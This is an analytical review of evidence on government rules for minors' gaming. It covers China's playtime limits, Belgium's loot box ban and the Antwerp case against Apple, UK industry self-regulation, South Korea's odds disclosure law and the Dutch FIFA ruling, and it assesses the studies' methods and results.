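*Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) followed 459 adolescents in rural China for a year from September 2021. Weekly phone gaming fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours among those who scored above the cut-off on a smartphone addiction scale, and from 2.7 to 2.4 hours among the rest. The first group's addiction scores fell by more than a quarter. But people chosen for an unusually high score tend to score lower the next time anyway, and the study has no comparison group exempt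 from the limits.

The school calendar can also cause changes that look like effects of the gaming restrictions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Potential effects of a gaming restriction policy*, surveyed 546 students during the summer holidays, the school term and the winter holidays. Internet use fell during the term and partly rebounded in the winter holidays. The researchers think the restrictions may have helped, but that holidays and growing up may also explain the pattern.

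The best evidence comes from Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* (2026), published in the *Journal of Development Economics*. The paper uses a national household survey and a difference-in-differences method to compare minors with slightly older teenagers, who were free to play. The 2021 rule sharply reduced both gaming and total internet use among minors, though some kept playing. The 2025 working version estimates that high-school students' internet use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 21%, and that the share who played online games fell by 11 percentage points.

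The word "reduced" needs some care here, as the averages for high-school students in the working version show:

| | 2020 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet use per day, ages 16–17 | 256 minutes | 237 minutes | −19 minutes |
| Internet use per day, ages 18–19 | 272 minutes | 328 minutes | +56 minutes |
| Played online games, ages 16–17 | 59% | 60% | +1 point |
| Played online games, ages 18–19 | 57% | 63% | +6 points |
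| Played every day, ages 16–17 | 23% | 19% | −4 points |
| Played every day, ages 18–19 | 25% | 26% | +1 point |

Minors' internet use fell by only 19 minutes. Most of the estimated effect comes from the increase among older students, who spent almost an hour a day more online in 2022 than in 2020. If minors' use would have risen as much without the rule, the rule prevented a large increase. If something else raised only the older students' use, such as more freedom at home, the true effect is much smaller.

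The share of minors who played online games did not fall, partly because the 2022 sample contained more boys (53% of the minors, up from 45% in 2020). When Wang adjusts for sex, parents' education and other differences, the gap widens from 5 points to 11. But when Wang adds teenagers outside high school, the estimated fall in gaming shrinks to about 3 points and could easily be due to chance, while the fall in internet use remains large at 42 minutes.

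Wang checked whether the two age groups had followed parallel trends before the rule. Their internet use moved together from 2014 to 2018, which is reassuring, but the survey's questions on internet use changed in 2020, and it had no questions about games before then. Both the 2020 and 2022 surveys also took place during the pandemic. The rule probably reduced minors' gaming, but the size of the reduction is much less certain than the precise estimates suggest.

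Wang's results are compatible with those of Zendle and colleagues because a substantial fall among minors would barely change the average for all players, who are mostly adults. The two studies also focused on different rules, Zendle and colleagues on the first 11 weeks of the 2019 limits and Wang on the year after the much tighter 2021 limits.

The gap between Tencent's 88% fall and the surveys' 28% is at least partly due to what each covers. Tencent's figure covers the games with the strictest checks and leaves out children playing on adult accounts, while the surveys cover all games and may include offline play. The true fall in online play is probably between the two.

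### How many minors used an adult's account

*Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 430 children and teenagers who had played online games for at least two hours a day before the 2021 rule. Three months after the rule took effect, 14% said they used a relative's identity when a game shut them out, 3% said they rented an account, and 84.7% reported neither. Wang, however, cites reports from parents and students suggesting that about a third of minors use a parent's account.

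The lower figure is probably too low. Zhou and colleagues recruited the children through their teachers, which may have discouraged the children from admitting to breaking the law. A quarter of the sample (105 children) said they did not feel restricted from playing, but only 20 of them admitted to using another person's account. Some of the other 85 heavy players may have preferred offline games or lost interest, but that is unlikely to explain all of them.

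Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, makes the more serious criticism that Zhou and colleagues did not mention the 2019 limits. Those limits restricted minors to 90 minutes on an ordinary day, so a child who played online for two hours or more every day was already breaking the rules. Xiao, who also worked on the study by Zendle and colleagues, calls these children "counterplayers" and warns against treating them as typical of young gamers. In their reply, Zhou and colleagues accepted that readers should take the earlier rules into account, and added the larger sample of 2,715 minors.

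Xiao's point also makes the survey more useful as evidence about the 2019 rule. The teachers had invited 2,846 students, so at least 15% of them had been exceeding the 2019 limits by their own account. If 84.7% of those children then obeyed the 2021 rule, enforcement must have become far more effective. The fixed hour and Tencent's face scans are plausible reasons. Or many of the children may have kept playing as before and not said so.

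The limits' effects varied between families. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, children in rural areas and children whose parents often interrupted conversations to look at a phone were more likely to get around the limits. Yang and colleagues suggest that some grandparents let children use their phones without limit, and that children may also trick relatives into passing a face scan. In Wang's working version, internet use fell by 89 minutes a day among students in households of up to four people, while the fall in larger households was smaller and could have been due to chance. Wang suggests that children in larger households may have more adult accounts to borrow. Family income made no clear difference.

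Many parents evidently took part in the evasion. The industry survey found that some let their children register with the parents' identity cards. Defenders of South Korea's curfew regarded this as an acceptable way for parents to opt out. China's rule gives parents no official way to exempt their children, so parents who disagree with it can allow more gaming only by helping their children break it.

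### What minors did instead

Zhou and colleagues asked children who were heavy players what they did when the limits kept them from playing, and let them choose several answers. Of these players, 59% watched short videos, 51% watched cartoons or television series, 23% played games that the limits did not cover, and a fifth watched other people play games live. Some chose activities the government would have preferred, with 38% going out with family or friends and 36% playing sports.

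These answers show what children do during a blocked hour, but not whether the rule increased their viewing. A child who watched an hour of videos a day both before and after the rule would still have chosen that answer. Wang finds that minors' use of short videos did not rise significantly relative to older students' use. About 82% of the high-school students in the 2020 survey already watched them, and half did so every day. The industry survey reported that minors' use of short-video apps rose in 2022. All three results can be true if short videos were becoming more popular with teenagers in general, in which case the gaming limits would explain little of the rise in the industry survey.

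In a separate paper, *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, Wang uses the revenue of 791 popular iPhone apps to look for signs that minors switched to other apps. Revenue from games rated suitable for ages 9 and over fell by about 12% relative to non-game apps, while games with other age ratings showed no clear change. Revenue from book apps rose by about 23%. Many Chinese teenagers read serial novels on their phones, and a fifth of the children in the survey by Zhou and colleagues said they turned to online novels when they could not play. Wang's summary also reports a rise in social media revenue, but the increase in the main results is small enough to be due to chance.

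App revenue is a poor measure of children's time. Adults spend much more than minors, and a child can watch videos for hours without paying anything. The comparison may also exaggerate the fall in game revenue. If players moved from games to book apps, game revenue fell and book revenue rose, so Wang's method counts part of the move twice. And iPhones made up only about a fifth of smartphones in China.

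China also restricted homework and private tutoring in 2021, which complicates any comparison of that year with later ones. The restrictions should have given many children more free time, but according to Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of China’s Double Reduction Policy*, they led families to buy more tutoring and parents to spend more time helping with schoolwork. Either change could have affected how long children played and what their families spent on apps. This is less of a problem for Wang's survey results because both age groups were in high school.

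### Schoolwork

Wang finds no detectable short-run improvement in academic performance and no clear increase in study time. In the working version, the rule's estimated effect on students' class rank was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.29 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.26. A gain of that size would be large for an education policy, so the survey could have missed a worthwhile improvement, though not a dramatic one. It also relies on students' own reports of their rank.

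Wang therefore also used the results of a practice college entrance exam that 19,203 final-year students in the city of Binzhou took on 17 January 2022. The records include exact dates of birth. A student who turned 18 on 1 December 2021 had lived under the new limits for 91 days of the school year and could play freely for the last 48. A student born a month earlier could play freely for a month longer. If gaming harms grades, scores should start to fall with each month of age beyond 18, which would put a bend in the line relating scores to age. Economists call this method a regression kink design.

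The simplest calculation found such a bend. It implied that a term of unrestricted gaming lowered scores by about 0.11 standard deviations, which would mean the limits helped students. But the estimate changed greatly with the age range and the type of curve fitted, and in one version it reversed direction. The published article reports no robust effect on exam results.

The design also covers only final-year students, who were about to take a major exam and may have had little time for games anyway. High-school students in the national survey reported studying more than ten hours on a weekday, so an hour without games would not easily become another hour of study.

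Barwick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Distractions with Peer Influence*, studied three cohorts of students at a Chinese university over four years. The university assigned roommates at random, so heavy app users did not end up together by choice. Students used apps more when their roommates did, and heavier use lowered both their grades and their starting wages. The researchers estimate that extending China's three-hour limit on minors' gaming to university students would modestly raise their starting wages.

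This is consistent with Wang's result. University students manage their own time and can miss lectures to play games, while high-school students spend most of the day under supervision. The study also measures the effect of using apps less, whereas Wang measures the effect of a law that some children evaded. Wang's margin of error includes a modest benefit.

Barwick and colleagues also found that the limits affected people who were not subject to them. Many university students had friends under 18, which the team used as a natural experiment, one of the researchers told Stanford Social Innovation Review. When the friends played less, the students did too. Wang sees signs of the same effect in boarding schools, where 18-year-olds also cut back on daily gaming after the 2021 rule, although they were free to play. Because Wang compares minors with 18- and 19-year-olds, the true effect on minors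 may have been larger than the estimate.

### Sleep and well-being

The government justified the limits partly by the harm that gaming does to children's health, but Wang finds no clear gain in physical health. Sleep may even have become shorter. The text of the working version describes the change as about three minutes a night, but its own averages imply much more. Minors' sleep fell from 7.67 to 7.42 hours between 2020 and 2022, while older students' sleep rose slightly from 7.71 to 7.75. The difference is

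(7.42 − 7.67) − (7.75 − 7.71) = −0.29 hours,

or about 17 minutes a night. The result does not remain significant once Wang allows for the number of outcomes tested, so it may be chance. It is still hard to square with the idea that games had been keeping these teenagers awake.

There are also signs that the rule made some minors less happy. In the working version, happiness, life satisfaction and enjoyment of life fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with older students. Sadness and loneliness rose, but the increases could be due to chance. The published article presents this evidence as only suggestive. The 2020 survey took place during the pandemic, which may have affected the two age groups differently. A loss of well-being would still not be surprising, since the rule restricted a hobby that many teenagers share with their friends and offered no replacement.

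If minors spent almost an hour a day less online than they otherwise would have, it is unclear what they did instead. Wang finds no significant rise in study, exercise, reading or short-video use, and sleep did not increase. Minors may have spent the time on activities the survey did not ask about, such as sitting around with friends. The actual reduction may also have been smaller. People's estimates of their own screen time match device records poorly, and the gaming restrictions gave minors a new reason to understate theirs. Wang acknowledges that such under-reporting would make the rule look more effective than it was.

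## Belgium's ban on paid loot boxes

In 2018 Belgium's gambling regulator, the Gaming Commission, declared paid loot boxes illegal gambling, making Belgium the first country to ban them for everyone. The ban restricts what games may sell rather than how long children may play. Because it covers adults as well as minors, it needs no age checks, and children cannot get around it by borrowing a parent's login. It therefore avoids the main weaknesses of the South Korean and Chinese limits. But it failed because the regulator did not stop companies from selling loot boxes. Four years later, most of the top-earning phone games in Belgium still sold them.

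### Why loot boxes worry regulators

Loot boxes resemble slot machines because the reward may be worth much more or much less than the player paid. In games that let players trade, rare rewards have a market value, and outside websites let players sell them for cash or bet with them. This betting is called skin betting, after the "skins" that change how a character or weapon looks. Loot boxes differ from slot machines in that the buyer always gets something and only some games make it possible to turn rewards into money. But a child who has opened 20 packs without getting the one footballer they want is unlikely to feel that the other cards were worth the price.

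Some buyers also behave like gamblers. Researchers measure this with the Risky Loot Box Index, a questionnaire that asks, for instance, whether a player often feels compelled to open another box after the first, or has bought more after failing to get anything valuable, which gamblers call chasing losses. Denoo, Dupont and colleagues (2023) note in *Counterplay*, their study of Belgian schoolchildren, that players who score higher on the index also show more symptoms of problem gambling.

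Surveys have repeatedly found that people who spend more on loot boxes report more severe gambling problems. Xiao and colleagues (2025) also found this correlation, but they found no link between loot box spending and poor mental health. This is some evidence that loot boxes do not harm most buyers, but there could still be serious harm to a few heavy spenders, whose distress would hardly show in the average.

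The correlation between buying loot boxes and problem gambling does not show that either causes the other. Buying loot boxes may lead people to gamble, or people who already gamble too much may be drawn to loot boxes. Impulsive people may also be more likely to do both. Some of the correlation may come from the questionnaires, if some players count loot boxes when they answer questions about gambling. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same players for years or change what they can buy. Xiao (2022), in *Loot Boxes*, concluded that the nature and extent of any harm still needed research.

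The effect of a ban depends on why loot box spending and problem gambling are linked. If loot boxes cause problem gambling, keeping children away from them should reduce it later. If people with gambling problems seek out loot boxes, a ban will not reduce their number, but it could still stop game companies from taking their money. If temperament explains both, a child who cannot buy loot boxes may spend the money on some other risk.

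### The regulator's reading of the 1999 Gaming Act

Belgium's ban on paid loot boxes rests on an existing law, the Gaming Act of 1999. In 2017, the game *Star Wars: Battlefront 2* caused an outcry by putting some of its best-known characters in loot boxes. The following year, the Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes counted as games of chance under the act. Koen Geens, then minister of justice, supported this view and wanted to protect adults as well as children.

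The Act's definition has four elements: a game, a stake, a possible win or loss, and chance (4Nieuws, *Lootboxes*, 2026). Paid loot boxes clearly involve a stake and chance. A virtual footballer that its owner cannot sell is less obviously a win, but the Commission decided that it counts because such items have value to the people who buy them. IMGL (2025), an association of gambling lawyers, agrees and points to a man who spent almost €70,000 on loot boxes in a single game. Game currency counts as a stake if players can buy it with money, so a company cannot avoid the law by selling coins first and boxes second. Loot boxes that players can open only with currency earned in play remain legal.

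Belgian law provides licences for casinos but not for sellers of loot boxes, according to *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their "ban"* (Karhulahti, 2022), the published peer review of Xiao's study of the ban. A company that wants to obey the law must therefore stop selling loot boxes in Belgium. The Commission threatened companies that refused with criminal prosecution.

### How companies responded

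Some companies removed the loot boxes but kept their games on sale. Electronic Arts, which makes the FIFA football games, stopped selling its game currency to Belgian players in 2019, so they could no longer pay for packs of footballers. Other games, such as *Diablo Immortal*, were unavailable in Belgium. Its maker, Blizzard, told players that downloading the game in a neighbouring country such as France was illegal, but that it had not banned anyone for doing so in similar cases.

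Compliance sometimes varied between versions of the same game. Denoo and colleagues found that Belgians could not get *Genshin Impact*, one of the world's top-earning games, on a PlayStation, but could download it and buy its random rewards on an iPhone or a PC. They suggest one reason for such gaps is that a person reviews each console game and gives it an age rating before its European release, while phone and PC games are far more numerous and get at most an automated rating.

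The ban also put players who stayed within the rules at a disadvantage in competitions against foreigners who could buy better teams. Denoo and colleagues add that in games that sell faster progress, players who cannot pay have to play for longer to get the same rewards. A rule against compulsive spending could therefore lead some children to play for longer.

### Loot boxes in the 100 top-earning iPhone games

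In 2022 Leon Xiao checked how many companies had complied with the ban. *Breaking Ban* (2023) reports his search for random rewards sold for real money in the 100 iPhone games that earned the most in Belgium. Independent experts approved the research plan before he collected any data, so he could not adjust the method or the predictions to fit the results.

The plan listed three predictions that should come true if the ban worked: the top games would sell no loot boxes, games rated suitable for young players would sell none, and loot boxes would be rarer than in other countries. All three failed. Of the 100 games, 82 still made money from random rewards, as did 80.2% of those rated suitable for ages 12 and over. Loot boxes were more common than earlier studies had found in other countries, though some of those studies had not counted simulated casino games, in which players bet game currency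 and cannot win money.

The result depends somewhat on whether casino games are counted. The Gaming Commission told Xiao that they are gambling under Belgian law, which supports his decision to include them. Karhulahti noted that excluding them removed 15 games from the sample. Even if all 15 were among the 82 games found selling loot boxes, 67 other games in the sample of 100 still sold them.

Some of the other games were also difficult to classify. In *Wild Rift*, players could not buy the energy that opened loot boxes, but they could buy a season pass and then earn the energy by playing. Karhulahti doubted that this amounted to selling loot boxes and pointed out that the true share could be lower than 82% as well as higher. A few such cases would not change the conclusion that most of the games were breaking the law as the Commission interpreted it.

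Xiao also warned that the ban might reward the companies that ignored it, because when a law-abiding company withdraws its game, players may move to one that still sells loot boxes. This is plausible, but a list of top-earning games cannot prove it. Fans of the withdrawn game may stop playing instead of switching, and one reviewer pointed out that when a popular game leaves, every game below it moves up the ranking even if none of them gains players.

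The same reasoning applies to the 82% figure, which measures how common loot boxes were among the games that remained. In an invented example, Belgians spend €10 million a month on loot boxes, €4 million of it in 25 games that then leave the country. If another 25 games with loot boxes replace them in the top 100, the share of top games with loot boxes is unchanged, although spending on them may have fallen by as much as 40%. Xiao's result shows that a Belgian child with an iPhone could still buy loot boxes easily, but not how much less Belgians spent on them than before the ban.

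Reviewers also questioned the word "ineffective" in Xiao's title. Karhulahti compared the ban with a 2003 Finnish law that requires cyclists to wear helmets but carries no fine. Helmet use in Finland rose slowly from 35% to 60%, although nobody knows how much of the increase the law caused. An unenforced rule can change habits over time. The Belgian ban, however, required companies to change their games, and four years after the announcement most of the top-earning games had not changed.

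### Why enforcement failed

The Gaming Commission relied on companies to obey its announcement. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, writes that Belgium then remained largely silent until a court case in 2025. A threat of prosecution worries a large publisher with a reputation to protect much more than it worries a distant company with no reason to expect enforcement. Karhulahti adds that nobody had asked the companies that kept selling loot boxes why they did so. Some may never have heard of the ban, and others may have thought the regulator's interpretation was wrong.

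Enforcing the ban would also take a lot of work. The regulator has to play a game to find out whether it sells random rewards, new games appear every day, and companies can add random rewards to existing games in later updates. App store companies are in a much better position to act, since they check games before listing them and take a commission on most purchases. Denoo and colleagues criticise Apple and Valve, which owns the PC games store Steam, for doing little to comply with Belgian law.

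The justice minister, Vincent Van Quickenborne, accepted the findings of Xiao's study in August 2022, according to *The Belgian 'ban' on loot boxes did NOT work* (Xiao, 2023). Within two months of the study's first appearance, the puzzle game *Empires & Puzzles* had blocked purchases in Belgium, and Roblox, a platform popular with children, had also taken steps to comply. The timing does not prove that the study caused these changes, but it suggests that the companies could have complied much earlier.

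In a notice of September 2022, the Commission described a general ban as difficult to enforce and suggested that allowing some loot boxes under set conditions might protect players better. In December 2024 it concluded that a ban on paid random items was not desirable. Companies had even less reason to fear prosecution because the regulator was arguing against its own rule.

Xiao searched the public advertising records of Meta and TikTok and found that companies were widely promoting games with illegal paid loot boxes to Belgian users. Anyone can search these records, whereas an inspector has to play a game to discover its contents. In March 2025 Katia Segers, a member of the Flemish Parliament, questioned the government about Xiao's findings.

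### How young people got round the ban

Where companies did comply, some young players found other ways to buy loot boxes. Between November 2021 and March 2022, Denoo and colleagues surveyed 2,289 pupils aged 11 to 18 in 13 Flemish secondary schools. They told pupils who had bought or opened a loot box in the past year that Belgium no longer allowed people to buy loot boxes with real money, and asked how they got theirs. Of the 453 usable answers, 124 came from pupils who clearly described a way round the ban, and the other 329 formed a comparison group.

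| Method | Pupils who described it |
|---|---|
| Changing the country of an account, most often to the Netherlands | 59 |
| Using a VPN | 32 |
| Buying from outside websites | 16 |
| Switching to a device on which the game still sold loot boxes | 15 |
| Trading with other players, such as friends abroad | 10 |
| Buying vouchers or scratch cards in shops | 5 |
| Hacking or cheating | 5 |
| Unclear answers | 13 |

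Some pupils described several methods, so the numbers add up to more than 124. Most methods required little skill. On a PlayStation, a player could often create a second account with a foreign address and use it to make purchases. Players could find instructions in online videos and on gaming news sites.

Some companies made the ban harder to get around than others. Denoo and colleagues bought FIFA currency from outside websites to test two versions of the game. The code worked on a PC even though the account was registered in Belgium, but no money arrived on a PlayStation 5. Players who changed their PlayStation account's country lost their money without receiving any FIFA currency. A block can therefore work if a company checks the player's location and not just the account's country. Xiao, by contrast, could get past the block in one of the top 50 games with a VPN, and the block once failed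 at Brussels airport even without a VPN.

The pupils who got round the ban differed from the comparison group in several ways, though both groups were 13.9 years old on average:

| | Got round the ban | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Boys | 86% | 67% |
| Opinion of own gaming ability (0–100) | 78 | 63 |
| Gaming disorder score (0–36) | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| Risky Loot Box Index (5–35) | 13.7 | 9.6 |
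| Watching others open loot boxes (1 = never, 7 = every day) | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Selling loot box rewards for money (1 = never, 7 = every day) | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The difference in risky loot box use is the most worrying for the ban's supporters. After adjusting for age, sex and other characteristics, Denoo and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the index of risky use raised the odds that a pupil had got round the ban by about 9%. The four-point gap between the groups therefore corresponds to about 40% higher odds (1.088⁴ ≈ 1.40). Gaming disorder no longer made a clear difference once they accounted for risky loot box use. The groups did not differ in persistence or desire for fun.

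The survey questioned each pupil only once, so it cannot show whether risky habits or knowing a way round the ban came first. Players with risky habits may have looked harder for a way round it, or those who knew a way may have developed risky habits because they kept buying. In either case, the ban was least effective for some of the young people who most needed protection.

However, the comparison group included pupils who bought loot boxes in phone games without knowing that this was illegal. They did not need to get round the ban because nobody was enforcing it, just as many Australian children did not need tricks to keep their social media accounts. Of the pupils who got round the ban, 63% played on a PC and 50% on a phone, compared with 43% and 69% in the comparison group. The researchers note that companies mostly complied in big console and PC games and mostly did not in phone games.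 So the survey partly compares keen players of big games, who encountered the ban, with phone players who never did.

The survey also does not show how common circumvention is. The 124 pupils made up 27% of those who gave a usable answer, 13% of the 931 who had recently bought or opened a loot box, and 5% of everyone surveyed. None of these is a reliable estimate for Belgium. About half of the 931 left the question blank, and some others refused to tell. The researchers also counted pupils whose answers showed clear knowledge of a method, unless they denied using it or said they had stopped, so a few of the 124 may never have tried one. The question also told pupils that there were ways round the ban.

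### The Antwerp case against Apple

In January 2025 a Belgian court confirmed that paid loot boxes are illegal. The claimant, known as Mr LS, had a gambling problem and had spent tens of thousands of euros over ten months on loot boxes in *Top War: Battle Game*, which he had downloaded on his iPhone. He sued Apple rather than the game's publisher, River Game, and demanded €67,813.03 in damages plus a provisional €20,000, according to *CJEU considering liability of App Store providers for unlawful loot boxes*, a summary by the law firm RPC.

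On 16 January the Enterprise Court of Antwerp, which hears commercial disputes, held that the game was a game of chance. According to *In-Game Loot Boxes*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, the court also held that Apple had broken Belgian gambling law by offering and promoting the game in the App Store. The court cited Xiao's research on the App Store.

Apple's liability still depended on whether the EU's safe harbour rule covered an app store that sells a gambling game. In many cases, this rule protects companies from liability for other people's content that they merely store. The Antwerp court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether the rule applies to gambling apps at all and whether an app counts as "information" that a company stores for others. MLex's *Apple mobile-game 'loot boxes' case referral to EU's top court published* (2025) reports that the questions appeared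 in the EU's official journal in April. Soon afterwards Apple settled with Mr LS, and the Court of Justice never answered the questions.

According to IMGL Magazine (2025), Apple could well have lost, because it reviews every app before listing it, processes the payments and profits from them. A final ruling against Apple could have done more to enforce the ban than warnings to publishers. Apple would have had a strong financial reason to remove games with paid loot boxes from its Belgian store, and it could have removed every publisher's at once. The settlement left the legal question open, and the next claimant will have to pay for a new case and wait for a ruling.

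### Attempts at reform in 2026

On 24 November 2026 Jessy Salenbien, a member of the Belgian parliament for the Flemish socialist party Vooruit, introduced a bill to name loot boxes in the Gaming Act. It would define them as random virtual rewards that a player gets in return for a stake. Salenbien argues that grey areas in the current law make enforcement difficult and create legal uncertainty. If parliament passes the bill, it will take effect at the start of the third month after publication.

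4Nieuws objects that a clearer definition will not by itself make foreign publishers change their games. This is a good objection, especially since the Antwerp court found the old wording clear enough to call loot boxes illegal. A definition would help a prosecutor against a company that disputes the Commission's interpretation, but only if someone prosecutes. The bill also goes in the opposite direction from the Commission, which has spent years asking whether to replace the ban with conditions.

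An EU-wide rule may matter more than Belgium's ban. *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would, among other things, stop games from selling loot boxes to under-18s throughout the EU. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it. A publisher loses little by leaving Belgium or ignoring its ban, but would find it much harder to leave or ignore the whole EU.

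### Spending and gambling harm

The ban's effect on the Belgian minors it was meant to protect is unknown, because no study has measured whether they spent less on loot boxes after 2018 or whether fewer of them developed gambling problems. Xiao counted games that sold loot boxes. Denoo and colleagues asked pupils how they got loot boxes, but their survey took place more than three years after the ban began, and there was no earlier survey to compare it with.

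A good study would need purchase records from before and after the ban. Apple, Google and the large publishers have them, at least for accounts they know belong to minors. A researcher could use difference-in-differences to compare spending by Belgian minors with spending by minors in a country that did not ban loot boxes. The study should separate loot boxes from other purchases, because a boy who can no longer buy a €10 pack of footballers may buy a €10 costume for his character instead. His spending would be the same, but he would know what he was buying. Gambling problems would be harder to study, because they affect only a small share of teenagers and may take years to appear.

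Even a careful study might find little change in phone games, where many companies never stopped selling loot boxes. That would show that the ban did not work as applied, but not what would happen if companies obeyed it. The best test of an obeyed ban is probably a game that complied, such as FIFA, whose Belgian players lost the option to pay for packs in 2019 while players in most other countries kept it.

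## Loot box rules short of a full ban

Most governments that have acted on loot boxes still let companies sell them, at least to adults. The United Kingdom asked the games industry to write its own rules. China, Taiwan and South Korea require probability disclosure by law, and Dutch regulators interpret general consumer law as requiring it too. Brazil bans loot boxes in games that minors are likely to play. Rating bodies in Australia and Europe have raised the age ratings of games that sell them. Leon Xiao and co-authors have checked phone games in several of these countries using similar methods, so their results can be compared to see which kinds of rules companies obey.

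### The United Kingdom's industry rules

In July 2022 the British government concluded that loot boxes were not gambling under the Gambling Act 2005. It found an association between loot boxes and gambling harm, but no proof that one caused the other. Instead of proposing a law, it convened a working group of games companies, as DCMS's *Loot boxes in video games*, a statement by the culture ministry, describes. On 18 July 2023 the industry's trade body, Ukie, published 11 principles and gave companies a year to adopt them. Outsiders can test three:

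- **Consent:** nobody under 18 should be able to get a paid loot box without a parent's or guardian's consent or knowledge.
- **Notice:** players should learn that a game sells loot boxes before they buy or download it.
- **Odds:** companies should publish the chance of getting each reward.

Only the consent rule was new. Apple had required games to publish odds since 2019 or earlier, and advertising rules already required notice.

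Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, examined the UK's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games on each of two dates: 18 January 2024 and 18 July 2024, when the one-year grace period ended. They played each game for an hour, giving their age as 17 whenever a game asked, and found paid loot boxes in 83 of the January games and 81 of the July games.

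No game asked for a parent's consent before selling a loot box. Some asked players their age, but all of them accepted whatever the player typed or tapped. *Coin Master* asked players to affirm that they were over 18 and offered only a "confirm" button. *Toy Blast*, which Apple rated suitable from age 4, turned away anyone who gave an age under 18 and then let them enter a different age. The July compliance rate is 12.5% if it includes every game that an honest 17-year-old could not enter. The researchers later spent real money in almost all the July games with loot boxes, in case a request for consent appeared only when a player opened a box, but they found no such request.

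*UK gaming sector pushes back against study criticizing loot box use* (Figueiredo, 2025) reports that Ukie rejected the study when it came out, and the trade news site mobilegamer.biz reports that Ukie also questioned the researchers' motives. Its main objection to the method was that the consent test ignored controls built into the phone, such as Apple's Ask to Buy, which sends a child's purchase to a parent for approval. This is a fair point, because a family that uses Ask to Buy does have some control. But the parent usually sees a request for game currency, such as gems, and isn't notified when the child later spends it on loot boxes. *Dragon Ball Z Dokkan Battle* asked players not to use Ask to Buy because it could cause errors. Ukie's objection also doesn't apply to notice and odds.

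The share of games that gave notice in the App Store rose from 9.6% to 23.5%, but players always had to tap "more" and read through the game's description to find it. The share that published odds for at least one loot box barely changed, from 59.0% to 63.0%. Only 11 of 83 games in the January sample and 7 of 81 in the July sample published odds for every loot box the researchers found. That drop of four games may only reflect which boxes the researchers came across in an hour. Many games published odds for their main loot box but not for smaller random purchases, which Ukie's broad definition also covers.

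Ukie had told mobilegamer.biz that companies breaking the rules could face "severe fines" and removal from app stores. Xiao and Lund tested this by sending lists of offending games, with evidence, to Ukie and the ministry in June 2024. All 81 games that had broken the rules on notices or odds stayed in the App Store. Of the 72 that had given no notice and still sold loot boxes, 11 added a notice. None of the 70 that had left out odds became compliant.

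Ukie cannot fine anyone or remove a game, so it depends on app stores and rating bodies to enforce its rules. They can enforce only their own contracts with companies, and none of those contracts contains the consent rule. Even members of the working group broke the rules they had helped design. Electronic Arts, for example, did not disclose the odds for some loot boxes in *Golf Clash*.

The government has since reached a similar conclusion. Research it commissioned found that the protections "have not been fully effective", according to DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026). Of nearly 2,500 children surveyed, 45% had spent money on loot boxes. Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026) adds that the researchers surveyed whichever schools they could reach, and that the figure includes spending on game currency,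 which can also buy items that are not random. The share for loot boxes alone is therefore probably lower. The researchers also played eight phone games with paid loot boxes, two of which gave odds for every box.

About a third of parents had never heard of loot boxes or the currency that buys them. A consent rule does little for these families even if companies obey it, because parents can't make a real decision about a purchase they don't understand. The government now wants parents to understand the risks before they agree. Ukie has accepted a four-point plan on age assurance, awareness, information and monitoring. According to *UK Loot Box Plan* (Tupikova, 2026), the plan is due in late January 2027, and ministers will consider legislation if progress is slow.

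### South Korea's disclosure law

South Korea also began with self-regulation. From 2017 the industry's own monitor reported that more than 90% of games published their odds, and each month it named those that did not. *Dota 2*, an American game, stayed on the list for more than five years. In January 2024 the Fair Trade Commission, the consumer regulator, fined the Korean company Nexon 11.6 billion won (about US$8.9 million) for knowingly publishing false odds in *MapleStory*.

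By then the National Assembly had passed a law, which took effect on 22 March 2024. Companies must publish the chance of getting each item as well as each class of items. Otherwise, a game could state a 2% chance of a "legendary" character without revealing that the most popular of ten such characters is much rarer than the others. Companies must also disclose any time limits on a loot box and any guarantee of a reward after a set number of purchases.

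A company that fails to publish odds risks punishment only if it ignores a government order to correct the problem. The maximum penalty is two years in prison for those responsible or a fine of 20 million won (about US$14,500). *Better than industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Park, 2025) calls this fine negligible for large companies.

Xiao and Park checked the 100 top-earning iPhone games in South Korea during the first weeks of the law. They found loot boxes in 90 games, of which 76 (84.4%) published odds for the loot box they examined. Only 60.0% gave the chance of getting each item. Some companies had tried and failed to comply. A button in Electronic Arts' football game led to an error page, and *Brawl Stars* published its odds only on a support website and in English, although the game was in Korean.

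The Game Rating and Administration Committee, which enforces the law, had examined 1,255 cases by July 2024 and asked for 266 corrections. According to KoreaGameDesk, an industry news site, 27 of the committee's 99 staff monitor loot boxes, and only eight cases since March 2024 have led to prosecution or a blocking order. Prosecutions may be rare partly because most companies correct the problem when asked, but KoreaGameDesk criticises this approach because companies can profit from hidden odds until they are warned. Since August 2025 companies have also faced punitive damages for breaking the rules, and the Fair Trade Commission separately fines companies that publish false odds, according to the law firm Shin & Kim.

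The compliance rates don't measure whether the published odds are true. A researcher can see that a game advertises a 1% chance, but would have to open thousands of boxes to check it. In Nexon's case, the evidence came from internal company documents, which a regulator, unlike a player, can demand.

### The Dutch gambling case and the rules that remained

The Netherlands, like Belgium, first tried to use gambling law. The Dutch gambling authority ordered Electronic Arts to stop selling player packs in its FIFA games or pay up to €10 million, and a court in The Hague upheld the order in 2020. In March 2022 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, overturned the order.

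The case depended on whether a pack was a game in its own right. The gambling authority argued that it was, because a player pays, chance decides the contents, and some players sold valuable footballers outside the game. The Council of State decided that the packs were part of a larger football game, where players mostly obtain and use them, and that skill matters more than chance in that game. A game of skill does not need a gambling licence. Many other loot boxes also feed into a larger game, so the ruling made it hard to use gambling law against them. The Belgian regulator had avoided this problem by treating the purchase of the loot box as the gamble.

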